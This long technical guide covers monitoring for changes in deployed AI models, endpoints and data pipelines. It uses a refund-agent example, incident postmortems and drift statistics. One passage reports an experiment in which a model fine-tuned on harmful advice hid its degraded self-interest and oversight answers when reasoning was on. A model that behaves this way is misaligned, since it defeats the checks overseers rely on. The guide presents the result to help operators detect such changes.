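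The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 76% of the endpoints after trying up to 2,000 prompts on each, and on 78% when they included models that have to reason before they answer. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight changes. One is confirmed in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had started answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

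B3IT may need new border inputs after every detected change, because a prompt that produces a tie in one model rarely produces one in another. Some newer models are also harder to test. OpenRouter's documentation states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, operators can't turn off that model's reasoning, and the API leaves the reasoning text empty by default, so operators can't see the first token. For models like these, operators will usually have to compare whole responses.

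### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several responses to each prompt from two systems. They measure the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, the distance between the systems is then

distance = (average similarity within the old responses) + (average similarity within the new ones) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

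If two old responses match in 12 positions on average, two new ones also match in 12, and an old and a new one match in only 8, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. A permutation test again shows how large a distance could arise by chance.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each. Some of the altered versions were quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save money), and others carried a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

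The TinyChange results show that this test misses many small changes. But it works on any prompt, so the shop could use real refund messages and look for changes in the replies its customers receive.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each check takes 800 short requests, but the prompts are the same for every model, so the operator doesn't have to find new ones after a change. In trials, the system detected a new model version and a switch of serving software at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small drop in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

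### What a detected change leaves open

These tests detect that the served system has changed, but not why. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues flagged a change in a model served by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Retraining could have set off the same alarm. Some endpoints change so often that alarms mean little. Another provider's version of the same model triggered one at nearly every check in November 2025, while the version from the model's own developer never did.

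A change can also be harmless. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two systems explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart because both systems failed, but in different ways. Gao and colleagues point out that one can instead compare just whether each response passes or fails. This tests for harm directly, but it misses changes that don't affect the pass rate.

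If the shop's hourly "x" check raises an alarm in the same week that refund errors increase, a change by the provider may be the cause. The shop should then run stored refund cases with known answers, or the full two-by-two comparison, before it asks the provider for a rollback. A model change three weeks before the errors began is a less likely cause, unless the shop's requests changed in the meantime and exposed a new weakness.

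A model can also change without triggering an alarm. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The test questions measured traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. This is one model with a deliberately induced fault, and refund decisions may behave differently. Still, running the fixed inputs at every reasoning setting the shop uses takes little effort.

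### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Fixed inputs with known answers can show whether a change does harm, but only if they are well chosen. Chen and colleagues used only primes in the first version of their paper, then switched to a test of 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell on the new test, from 84.0% in March 2023 to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

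That seems to contradict *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that found all four versions equally bad. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that no model could succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and roughly nineteen in twenty have a factor below 30. The March version correctly rejected 16,450, for example, because it ends in 0. It could probably recognize easy composites and guessed on hard ones, which would make both results right.

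GPT-4 may have changed its behavior without losing an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behavior, what it does in response to a given prompt. Fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. Results in the revised paper are consistent with this. When asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored just 59.6%, so most of its lead came from writing out its steps. The June version had stopped writing them out even when told to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might have brought the steps back, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is little help to a business whose existing prompts have stopped working.

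The refund shop could repeat the mistake in the first version of the paper. If all its stored cases were refunds that customers were owed, an agent that paid everyone would get a perfect score, and an update that made the agent more careful would appear to make it much worse. The test set also needs requests that the agent should refuse, with easy and difficult cases of each kind.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

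In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that its answers had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as reports became more frequent, and eventually found three bugs in its serving system.

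The oldest, a routing error, dated from August 5. It sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

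A second bug, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the reply. Answers to questions in English sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors.

An earlier workaround had been hiding the third bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they traced that fault to a mismatch in numerical precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround. This exposed the third bug, which was in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, the routine returned completely wrong results. The symptoms changed depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and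 fail the next time.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments throughout, but these tests did not detect the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a final score can hide them. The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms.

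A fixed-input monitor would have struggled with the early stage too. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server at random, the monitor needs about 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching that server at least once, which takes more than two weeks at one request an hour. At 16%, it needs 18 requests. Similarly, suppose a shop audits its own agent, which errs on half of the misrouted requests and 4% of the others. The agent's overall error rate would be 4.4% at the start, which an audit of 380 cases could not distinguish from 4%, and 11.4% in the worst hour.

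Anthropic said that specific feedback from users helped most, with examples of odd behavior and patterns across different uses. User reports about an older model, Claude Opus 3, led engineers to roll back the change behind the third bug on that model, a week after they rolled it back on Claude Haiku 3.5. To find the underlying fault, they isolated a piece of code that gave wrong results on the TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors. They could never reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

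Anthropic corrected the routing, replaced the approximate routine with an exact but slightly less efficient one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, where the routing error had occurred.

### Three harness changes in Claude Code, March and April 2026

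When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out the weights and the serving system, which narrowed the search to the harness. Because the fault was in the harness, a test prompt sent directly to the API would not have revealed it. Companies that ran their own harness on the API were unaffected, but those that had built their agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, received the faulty changes.

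In March, Anthropic lowered the program's default reasoning effort because long reasoning had made it look frozen. The company expected much shorter waits and only slightly weaker results, but people reported that the program seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default, so the company restored the old one on April 7.

The bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning made Claude forgetful and repetitive and led it to make odd tool choices. It also used up people's usage allowances faster, probably because each deletion forced the system to process text that it would otherwise have kept in a cache. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Claude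 Opus 4.7 found the bug when they later gave it the faulty code and the surrounding code to review, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Sessions left idle for more than an hour triggered this bug. Anthropic describes them as a corner case, but they may not be rare. Simon Willison counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A set of fixed inputs drawn from actual use would have included some idle sessions.

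The instruction to write less limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal tests, but the line-by-line removal that exposed the harm used a broader set of evaluations than those tests had. The loss appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although the company had written the line to make 4.7 less wordy.

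By April 20, Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes. It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, test every system prompt change broadly on each model, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. Operators still need to check the defaults when they move to a new model. The default effort level was high on Claude Opus 5 and is medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so an operator should set the level explicitly before comparing the two.

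Outsiders had found signs of the problem in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first toward editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This matches the causes Anthropic identified, though not all of Laurenzo's claims have been confirmed. An audit like this can't hold the environment constant, since the tasks may also have changed, but it can suggest which behavior to test with fixed inputs.

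InfoQ also reports that one user found that the instructions telling the model to be brief were still in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. The evidence is thin because the user's remedy countered five bad habits at once, and the improved results don't show which of them mattered.

### When there is no single cause

OpenAI investigated a similar episode with its coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025 and found no large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to reduce the number of variables. They also linked each user report to the hardware that had handled the conversation.

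The team ran the same evaluations on every type of hardware, found that some older machines did slightly worse, and retired those machines. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Engineers also compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions. They found two extra line breaks around the list of tools, which made no difference to the model's performance. The team also evaluated two months of prompt changes and found no harm.

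Part of the explanation was a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation has nearly filled the model's memory, Codex can summarize it and start again from the summary. Typical session length had held fairly steady, but a growing share of sessions used this feature, and evaluations confirmed that results got worse the more often it ran within a session. This was a weakness of the harness. Tibo also reports that people were connecting more outside tools to the agent. A fixed set of test sessions with few tools and no summaries would have missed both trends.

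## Detecting change in structured data

If the refund agent still makes the same decisions on fixed test inputs, the shop can examine the data the agent has been receiving. The order record is a good place to start because the shop can check each field against its type, usual range and source. It makes sense to look for data faults before testing for real shifts, because faults are often quicker to confirm and a statistical test can't show whether the orders have changed or the pipeline has started recording them wrongly.

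### Data faults that imitate real change

| Fault | What might happen at the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Delivery dates arrive blank and the pipeline fills in a default | Count the blanks before the pipeline fills them |
| Renamed field | "country" becomes "ship_country", so the agent sees no country | Compare field names and types with a stored list |
| Changed units | A price of $49.99 arrives as 4999 | Compare raw and processed values for the same order |
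| Duplicates | One order appears twice and the agent refunds both copies | Compare the number of rows with the number of distinct order numbers |
| Late feed | A parcel delivered on Monday still shows as "in transit" on Thursday | Record how old the data are at each decision |

Leest and colleagues describe what a pipeline has to record for such checks to work. It should flag each missing value before a default replaces it, because a filled-in zero looks like any other zero. It should also record whether each join succeeded, how old the stored data were, and which version of the code computed each field. A failed join blanks every field from one table, so the pattern of blanks can show which table failed to join.

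Some faults come from updates that nobody expected to affect the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) warns that a routine update to a hospital's record system can change the definition of a variable. A model trained on the old definition then receives different numbers for the same patients.

Several signs help to tell a fault from a real shift, though most have exceptions. A fault often starts abruptly, at the time of a software release. But a new returns policy also takes effect overnight, and a fault can appear gradually if the release reaches servers one by one. A fault may also affect one field and leave related fields alone. If more customers really live abroad, shipping costs and delivery times should rise along with the share of foreign addresses. But one broken source can disturb every field derived from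 it. Impossible values, such as a delivery date before the order date, are almost conclusive evidence of a fault, but many faults produce only plausible values.

An independent source usually gives the best evidence. The parcel carrier's invoices, for example, don't pass through the shop's own pipeline. If the order records show a surge in foreign orders and the invoices don't, the records are probably wrong.

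The timing of failures misled engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. One of its models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file of about 60 features that a database query regenerates every five minutes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that a change to database permissions made this query return duplicate rows. The change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too.

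The duplicates pushed the file over a limit of 200 features, which crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many genuine visitors. Most traffic recovered about three hours after the first errors, once engineers installed an earlier copy of the file. A check for duplicate rows could have stopped the bad file before it spread.

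Finding a fault doesn't prove it caused the model's errors. Leest and colleagues added five faults to twelve weeks of data from their music-streaming example. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model's predictions. Correcting a changed payment code would have helped more. In week 12, restoring some out-of-date activity figures would even have lowered the F1 score. An engineer who prioritized repairs by the number of affected records could easily have started with the wrong one.

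Checks can also raise too many alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes how engineers at Meta used to get an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a field fell by more than 30%. So many were false that the engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Meta's pipelines can have tens of thousands of fields, and the paper suggests that a simple rule like this may suit a pipeline with only a few.

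### Testing one field

Once the shop has ruled out the obvious faults, it can test whether a field's values have changed by more than chance. For a numeric field such as price, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Let F(v) be the share of orders that cost v or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

Suppose 60% of orders cost $50 or less in the reference period and 45% do now, and the gap is no larger at any other price. Then D = 0.15. With n orders in each period, the difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 orders and 0.086 for 500, so the shop could detect this change with 500 orders per period but not with 100.

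For categories such as country or payment method, the chi-square test compares the count in each category with the count expected if nothing had changed:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose 20 of 100 orders were cross-border in the reference period and 50 of 100 are now. If the true share had not changed, the best estimate of it would be 35%, and the expected counts would be 35 cross-border and 65 domestic orders in each period. Each of the four actual counts differs from its expected count by 15, so χ² = 2 × 15²/35 + 2 × 15²/65 ≈ 19.8. The 5% threshold for two categories is 3.84, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

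Both tests become more sensitive as the sample grows, and with enough data they flag changes too small to matter. The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead. It compares the old share p and the new share q of each category:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

For the cross-border orders:

PSI = (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.275 + 0.141 = 0.416

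By convention, a PSI above 0.25 counts as a large shift, so this one should raise an alarm. To apply PSI to prices, the shop would first have to sort them into bands, and the result would depend partly on where it sets the boundaries.

PSI and chi-square can give conflicting results. If the cross-border share rises from 20% to 21% in samples of 100,000 orders, χ² is about 31, far above the significance threshold, but the PSI is only 0.0006. If 2 of 10 orders are cross-border in one sample and 5 of 10 in the next, the PSI is 0.416, but chance could easily explain the difference. It is sensible to require both a significant chi-square result and a large PSI before acting.

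Large samples probably explain many of the false alarms that the KS test produced at Meta. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* attributes the false alarms to the test's reliance on D, the single largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, and gives the example of a field in which 1% of the values become outliers. In the textbook version of the test, that can move D by at most 0.01. But a gap of 0.01 is already significant with about 37,000 rows in each period, and Meta's daily datasets can reach several petabytes. The engineers had more success with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures the whole area between the curves, but calculating its p-values was too slow for more than about 10,000 fields.

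The choice of reference data also matters. Customer behavior changes regularly on weekends and shopping holidays, so comparing each day's data only with the previous day's will flag these changes as anomalies. A shop that compares January's returns with November's will find a shift every year.

None of these tests can show that the rise in cross-border orders is real, because a software release that filled blank country fields with a foreign default would produce the same PSI. If the carrier's invoices confirm the rise, the shop still has to work out how much of the extra error it explains, which the next section covers.

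### Testing many fields

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the shop tests 100 unchanged fields, it should expect about five false alarms. If the fields are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 fields, a field counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 / 100. That field and all those before it count as changed. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.012, and the rest are much larger,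 the Bonferroni correction flags the first two fields, while the false discovery rate procedure flags the first four, whose limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020.

Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to a software library for such tests, points out that these corrections can be far too strict when fields are correlated. If all 100 fields were copies of one another, the Bonferroni threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 0.05% instead of 5%, and the shop would miss many real changes.

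Meta's method, GATE, groups correlated fields. Every day it computes six statistics for each field, such as the mean and the share of filled-in values, and compares them with the previous week's. It then averages the results within each group, so one odd field among many normal ones rarely causes an alarm. In tests on two Instagram pipelines, the researchers set GATE and an earlier method to catch 90% of the days that led to a drop in model performance. At that setting, GATE's alarms were right 2.1 times as often, on average, as the earlier method's.

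GATE also helped engineers find a sound bug that had eluded them for several days. Most of the model's 10,000 or more fields had at least one abnormal statistic, but many of the fields in the most abnormal group related to audio, which led the engineers to the bug. A GATE alarm doesn't always mean the data is broken, because the researchers also counted days when users clicked much less than usual, and people can lose interest without any fault in the pipeline.

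Even a properly corrected set of single-field tests can miss a change in how fields combine. Suppose 20% of orders are cross-border and 20% cost more than $200, both in the reference period and now. In the reference period the two were independent, so 4% of orders were both. Now every order over $200 is cross-border, so 20% are both. The agent faces five times as many expensive cross-border refunds, even though neither field's distribution has changed.

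Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It uses a measure of similarity between two whole records a and b, often exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. It then compares the similarity of records within each period with the similarity of records across the two periods, as Gao and colleagues did for model responses. A permutation test shows whether the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

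Another option is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If nothing has changed, it can't do better than guessing on records it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of both, accuracy above about 54% on 500 unseen records would be unlikely to occur by chance. In the cross-border example, a classifier that called every cross-border order "new" and every domestic one "old" would be right 65% of the time. Seldon also describes a version that shows which fields the classifier relied on, so the operator knows where to look. The shop has to remove order numbers and dates before training, since they reveal a record's age even when nothing else has changed.

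### Monitoring over time

The tests so far compare two fixed batches. A shop that repeats them every day will collect false alarms, and a small but lasting change may never be large enough on any single day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

Here xₜ is today's figure and r is a reference value halfway between the normal level and the level the operator wants to detect. Suppose the shop grades 100 cases a day. It normally finds 4 errors and wants to detect a rise to 9, so r = 6.5. It sets the alarm at S = 8.

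| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

The alarm comes on day 7. A rule that flags only days more than three standard deviations above normal, here 10 errors or more, would have missed the change. A lower alarm threshold would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) also tracks errors directly. It keeps a running error rate p and its standard error s, and stores their values from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It signals drift when p + s exceeds p_min + 3s_min. Suppose the refund agent has a 4% error rate over 1,000 graded cases, so s is 0.62 percentage points and the limit is about 5.9%. If the error rate then jumps to 9%, DDM needs about 330 more graded cases to signal drift. If the jump comes after 10,000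 cases at 4%, DDM needs about 850, because the longer record dilutes the new errors.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, avoids this problem by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at many points. If the averages on the two sides of a split differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older part. While nothing changes, the window grows and the estimate of the average becomes more precise.

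Conformal test martingales give a stronger guarantee against false alarms. The idea is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed, and to treat large winnings as evidence of change:

1. Give each new case a score for how badly the prediction missed. For the refund agent, this could be the difference between the amount paid and the amount owed.
2. Compute p, the share of all cases so far, including the new one, whose scores are at least as large. Random numbers break any ties.
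3. Multiply the money in the account by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Setting ε to −1 bets on small values of p, meaning unusually bad misses. The choice of ε may depend only on past cases.

If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. An operator who raises an alarm when the account reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If errors become much larger and p is 0.1 for every new case, each bet multiplies the account by 1.4, and the operator raises the alarm after 14 cases.

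### WATCH

A standard conformal test martingale will eventually react to almost any change, including a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid these unnecessary alarms by running two martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs and needs no labels. The second scores the model's predictions, so it needs labeled cases.

When the first martingale detects a shift in the inputs, WATCH begins adjusting the second martingale for that shift. A classifier estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and WATCH weights old cases by that ratio. In the refund example, an old cross-border case would count 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and an old domestic case 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times. The second martingale stays low if the new prediction errors look like the reweighted old ones, and raises an alarm if they don't.

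| Input martingale | Adjusted martingale | Diagnosis in WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, for which the method has adjusted |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
| Low | High | Concept drift |

In an experiment with medical survey data, the model gave each prediction a range meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After 500 cases, the researchers changed the mix of inputs in a way that made the predictions slightly safer. The standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH did not, and it narrowed the ranges while keeping the right answer inside them about 90% of the time. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes in brightness, but it did when 70% of the photographs had severe changes.

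WATCH also detected concept drift quickly, after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labeled cases on three tabular datasets. With the same limit on false alarms, an existing method that tracks how often the ranges miss the right answer needed 537, 603 and 803. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the adjustment reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. Under a looser guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average, WATCH's lead over the existing method shrank, with WATCH needing 102, 156 and 143 cases and the existing method 111, 154 and 193.

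The diagnosis is less certain than the table suggests. When both martingales are high, the cause could also be a data fault, or concept drift that has changed the inputs, as a shorter return period might. In the medical survey data, each of the three kinds of shift produced the expected pattern, but those curves are averages over 200 runs, and an operator has only a single run to judge from.

A shift can still cause harm when WATCH can adjust for it. Suppose the agent has always made more mistakes on cross-border orders, and these orders become more common. The rise in errors would match what the reweighted old cases predict, so WATCH should not raise an alarm, even though more customers get wrong refunds. A model that predicts a range can at least widen it, but the refund agent has to pay a specific amount.

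Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee, which lacked a necessary condition in the first four versions of the paper. The condition is that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. This condition holds in the setting they designed WATCH for, so the correction does not affect the experiments. They leave an extension to AI agents for future work.

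### Whether input alarms are worth having

Monitoring inputs doesn't require knowing the right answers, and it can raise an alarm on the day something changes. With Leest and colleagues' streaming model, by contrast, it took 37 days to find out which subscribers had left. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) defends input monitoring because a significant change can indicate a new bug that needs fixing. Meta's sound bug is an example.

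Critics object that most operators want to know whether the model is performing worse, and that input alarms are a poor indicator of this. Panda and colleagues write that input-only methods tend to produce many false alarms because they react to shifts that don't affect the model. They consider detectors such as DDM and ADWIN more robust. Leest and colleagues likewise cite evidence that drift measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Concept drift can also occur without changing the inputs, as when the shop shortens its return period and customers don't notice.

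More sophisticated use of the inputs doesn't fully solve this problem. Leest and colleagues' method estimates a model's current performance from old labeled cases and a record of known data faults. It was usually more accurate than simpler estimates, but in the streaming example it missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled.

The two sides mostly disagree about what an alarm is for. Input alarms are good at finding broken data, so a shift can be worth investigating even if it hasn't yet hurt the model. They are much weaker evidence that the agent's decisions have become worse. The refund shop could use them to decide when to check its data feeds and grade extra cases, then rely on the graded cases to decide whether to change the agent.

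### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Hospitals faced this problem in spring 2020. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They lined up the figures by the date of the first COVID-19 case:

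| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled in six weeks, partly because the number of alerts grew by 43% and partly because the number of patients fell. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen to about 14%.

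The model probably hadn't changed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, so the same patient data should have produced the same score. The number of patients also fell sharply over the same weeks, which a fault in the sepsis inputs would not have caused, so a data fault is unlikely and the patients really were different.

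It is less clear whether the model had become worse. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, call the Michigan alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because a fever that once suggested sepsis might now mean COVID-19. Wong and colleagues, who did not measure the model's accuracy, are more cautious. They note that more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been for seriously ill patients.

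To answer the question, clinicians would have had to review a random sample of patients, with and without alerts, from before and after the first COVID-19 cases, because alert counts aren't enough. But the hospital had reason to pause the alerts whatever the answer. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched, and that hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

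In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but most institutions would still face many false alerts.

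## Finding what caused a rise in errors in structured data

Suppose the carrier's invoices confirm that cross-border orders have grown from 20% to 50% of the total. The refund agent has always made more mistakes on these orders, so the new mix must explain part of the rise in its error rate. The shop needs to know how large that part is. If the mix explains the whole rise, the agent's old weakness is now affecting more orders. If the agent also does worse than before on the same kind of order, something else has changed, and the shop still needs to find it.

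### Splitting the rise between mix and performance

The shop sorts its graded cases into two groups:

| | Share before | Share now | Error rate before | Error rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders | 80% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Cross-border orders | 20% | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| All orders | 100% | 100% | 4% | 9% |

If only the mix had changed, the error rate would now be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%. So the new mix adds 3 points, and worse performance on cross-border orders adds the other 2. In general, let pₖ and qₖ be the old and new shares of group k, and let eₖ and e′ₖ be its old and new error rates. Then

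rise = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) eₖ + Σ qₖ (e′ₖ − eₖ)

where the first sum is the mix part and the second is the performance part.

The shop could equally well change the performance first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the total would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 16% = 4.8%, so performance adds only 0.8 points and the mix adds 4.2. The two answers differ by 1.2 points, which is the 30-point rise in the cross-border share of orders times the 4-point rise in their error rate. Those errors required both changes, so assigning them to either one is a convention. An operator who reports this split should state the order of calculation and use the same order every month.

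*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps between groups.

Chance affects the performance part more than the mix part. In an audit of 380 cases per period, only about 76 of the old cases and 190 of the new ones would be cross-border. The 95% range for the performance part would then run from roughly −3 to 7 points, so the shop couldn't be sure that performance had changed. The mix part is more certain, at 3 points with a margin of about 2, because the shop knows the shares from all its orders. To reliably tell a 12% error rate from a 16% one, the shop would have to grade about 1,180 cross-border cases from each period.

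The split also depends on how the shop groups its orders, because the "performance" part is whatever the chosen groups don't explain. Suppose the agent's error rate has stayed at 10% on cross-border orders up to $200 and at 20% on more expensive ones. If the expensive ones have grown from 20% to 60% of cross-border orders, the cross-border error rate rises from 12% to 16%. All five points then come from the mix.

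### Cases with no counterpart in the old data

The formula needs an old error rate for every group. A shop that has just started to sell a new product doesn't have one, and with dozens of fields in each record, many new orders will resemble few or no old ones. The method that Cai and colleagues developed therefore compares performance only on kinds of case that are reasonably common in both periods. It builds an artificial "shared" mix in which each kind of case x has the weight

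s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of x. The weight is zero if x is missing from either period. The rise in errors then splits into three steps, from the old mix to the shared one, from old error rates to new ones, and from the shared mix to the new one. For the refund agent, the shared mix works out at 68% routine and 32% cross-border orders:

| Step | Error rate | Points added |
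|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, at old error rates | 4% to 5.17% | 1.17 |
| Old error rates to new ones, on the shared mix | 5.17% to 6.44% | 1.27 |
| Shared mix to new mix, at new error rates | 6.44% to 9% | 2.56 |

The two mix steps add up to 3.73 points, which lies between the 3 and 4.2 points from the simpler calculations.

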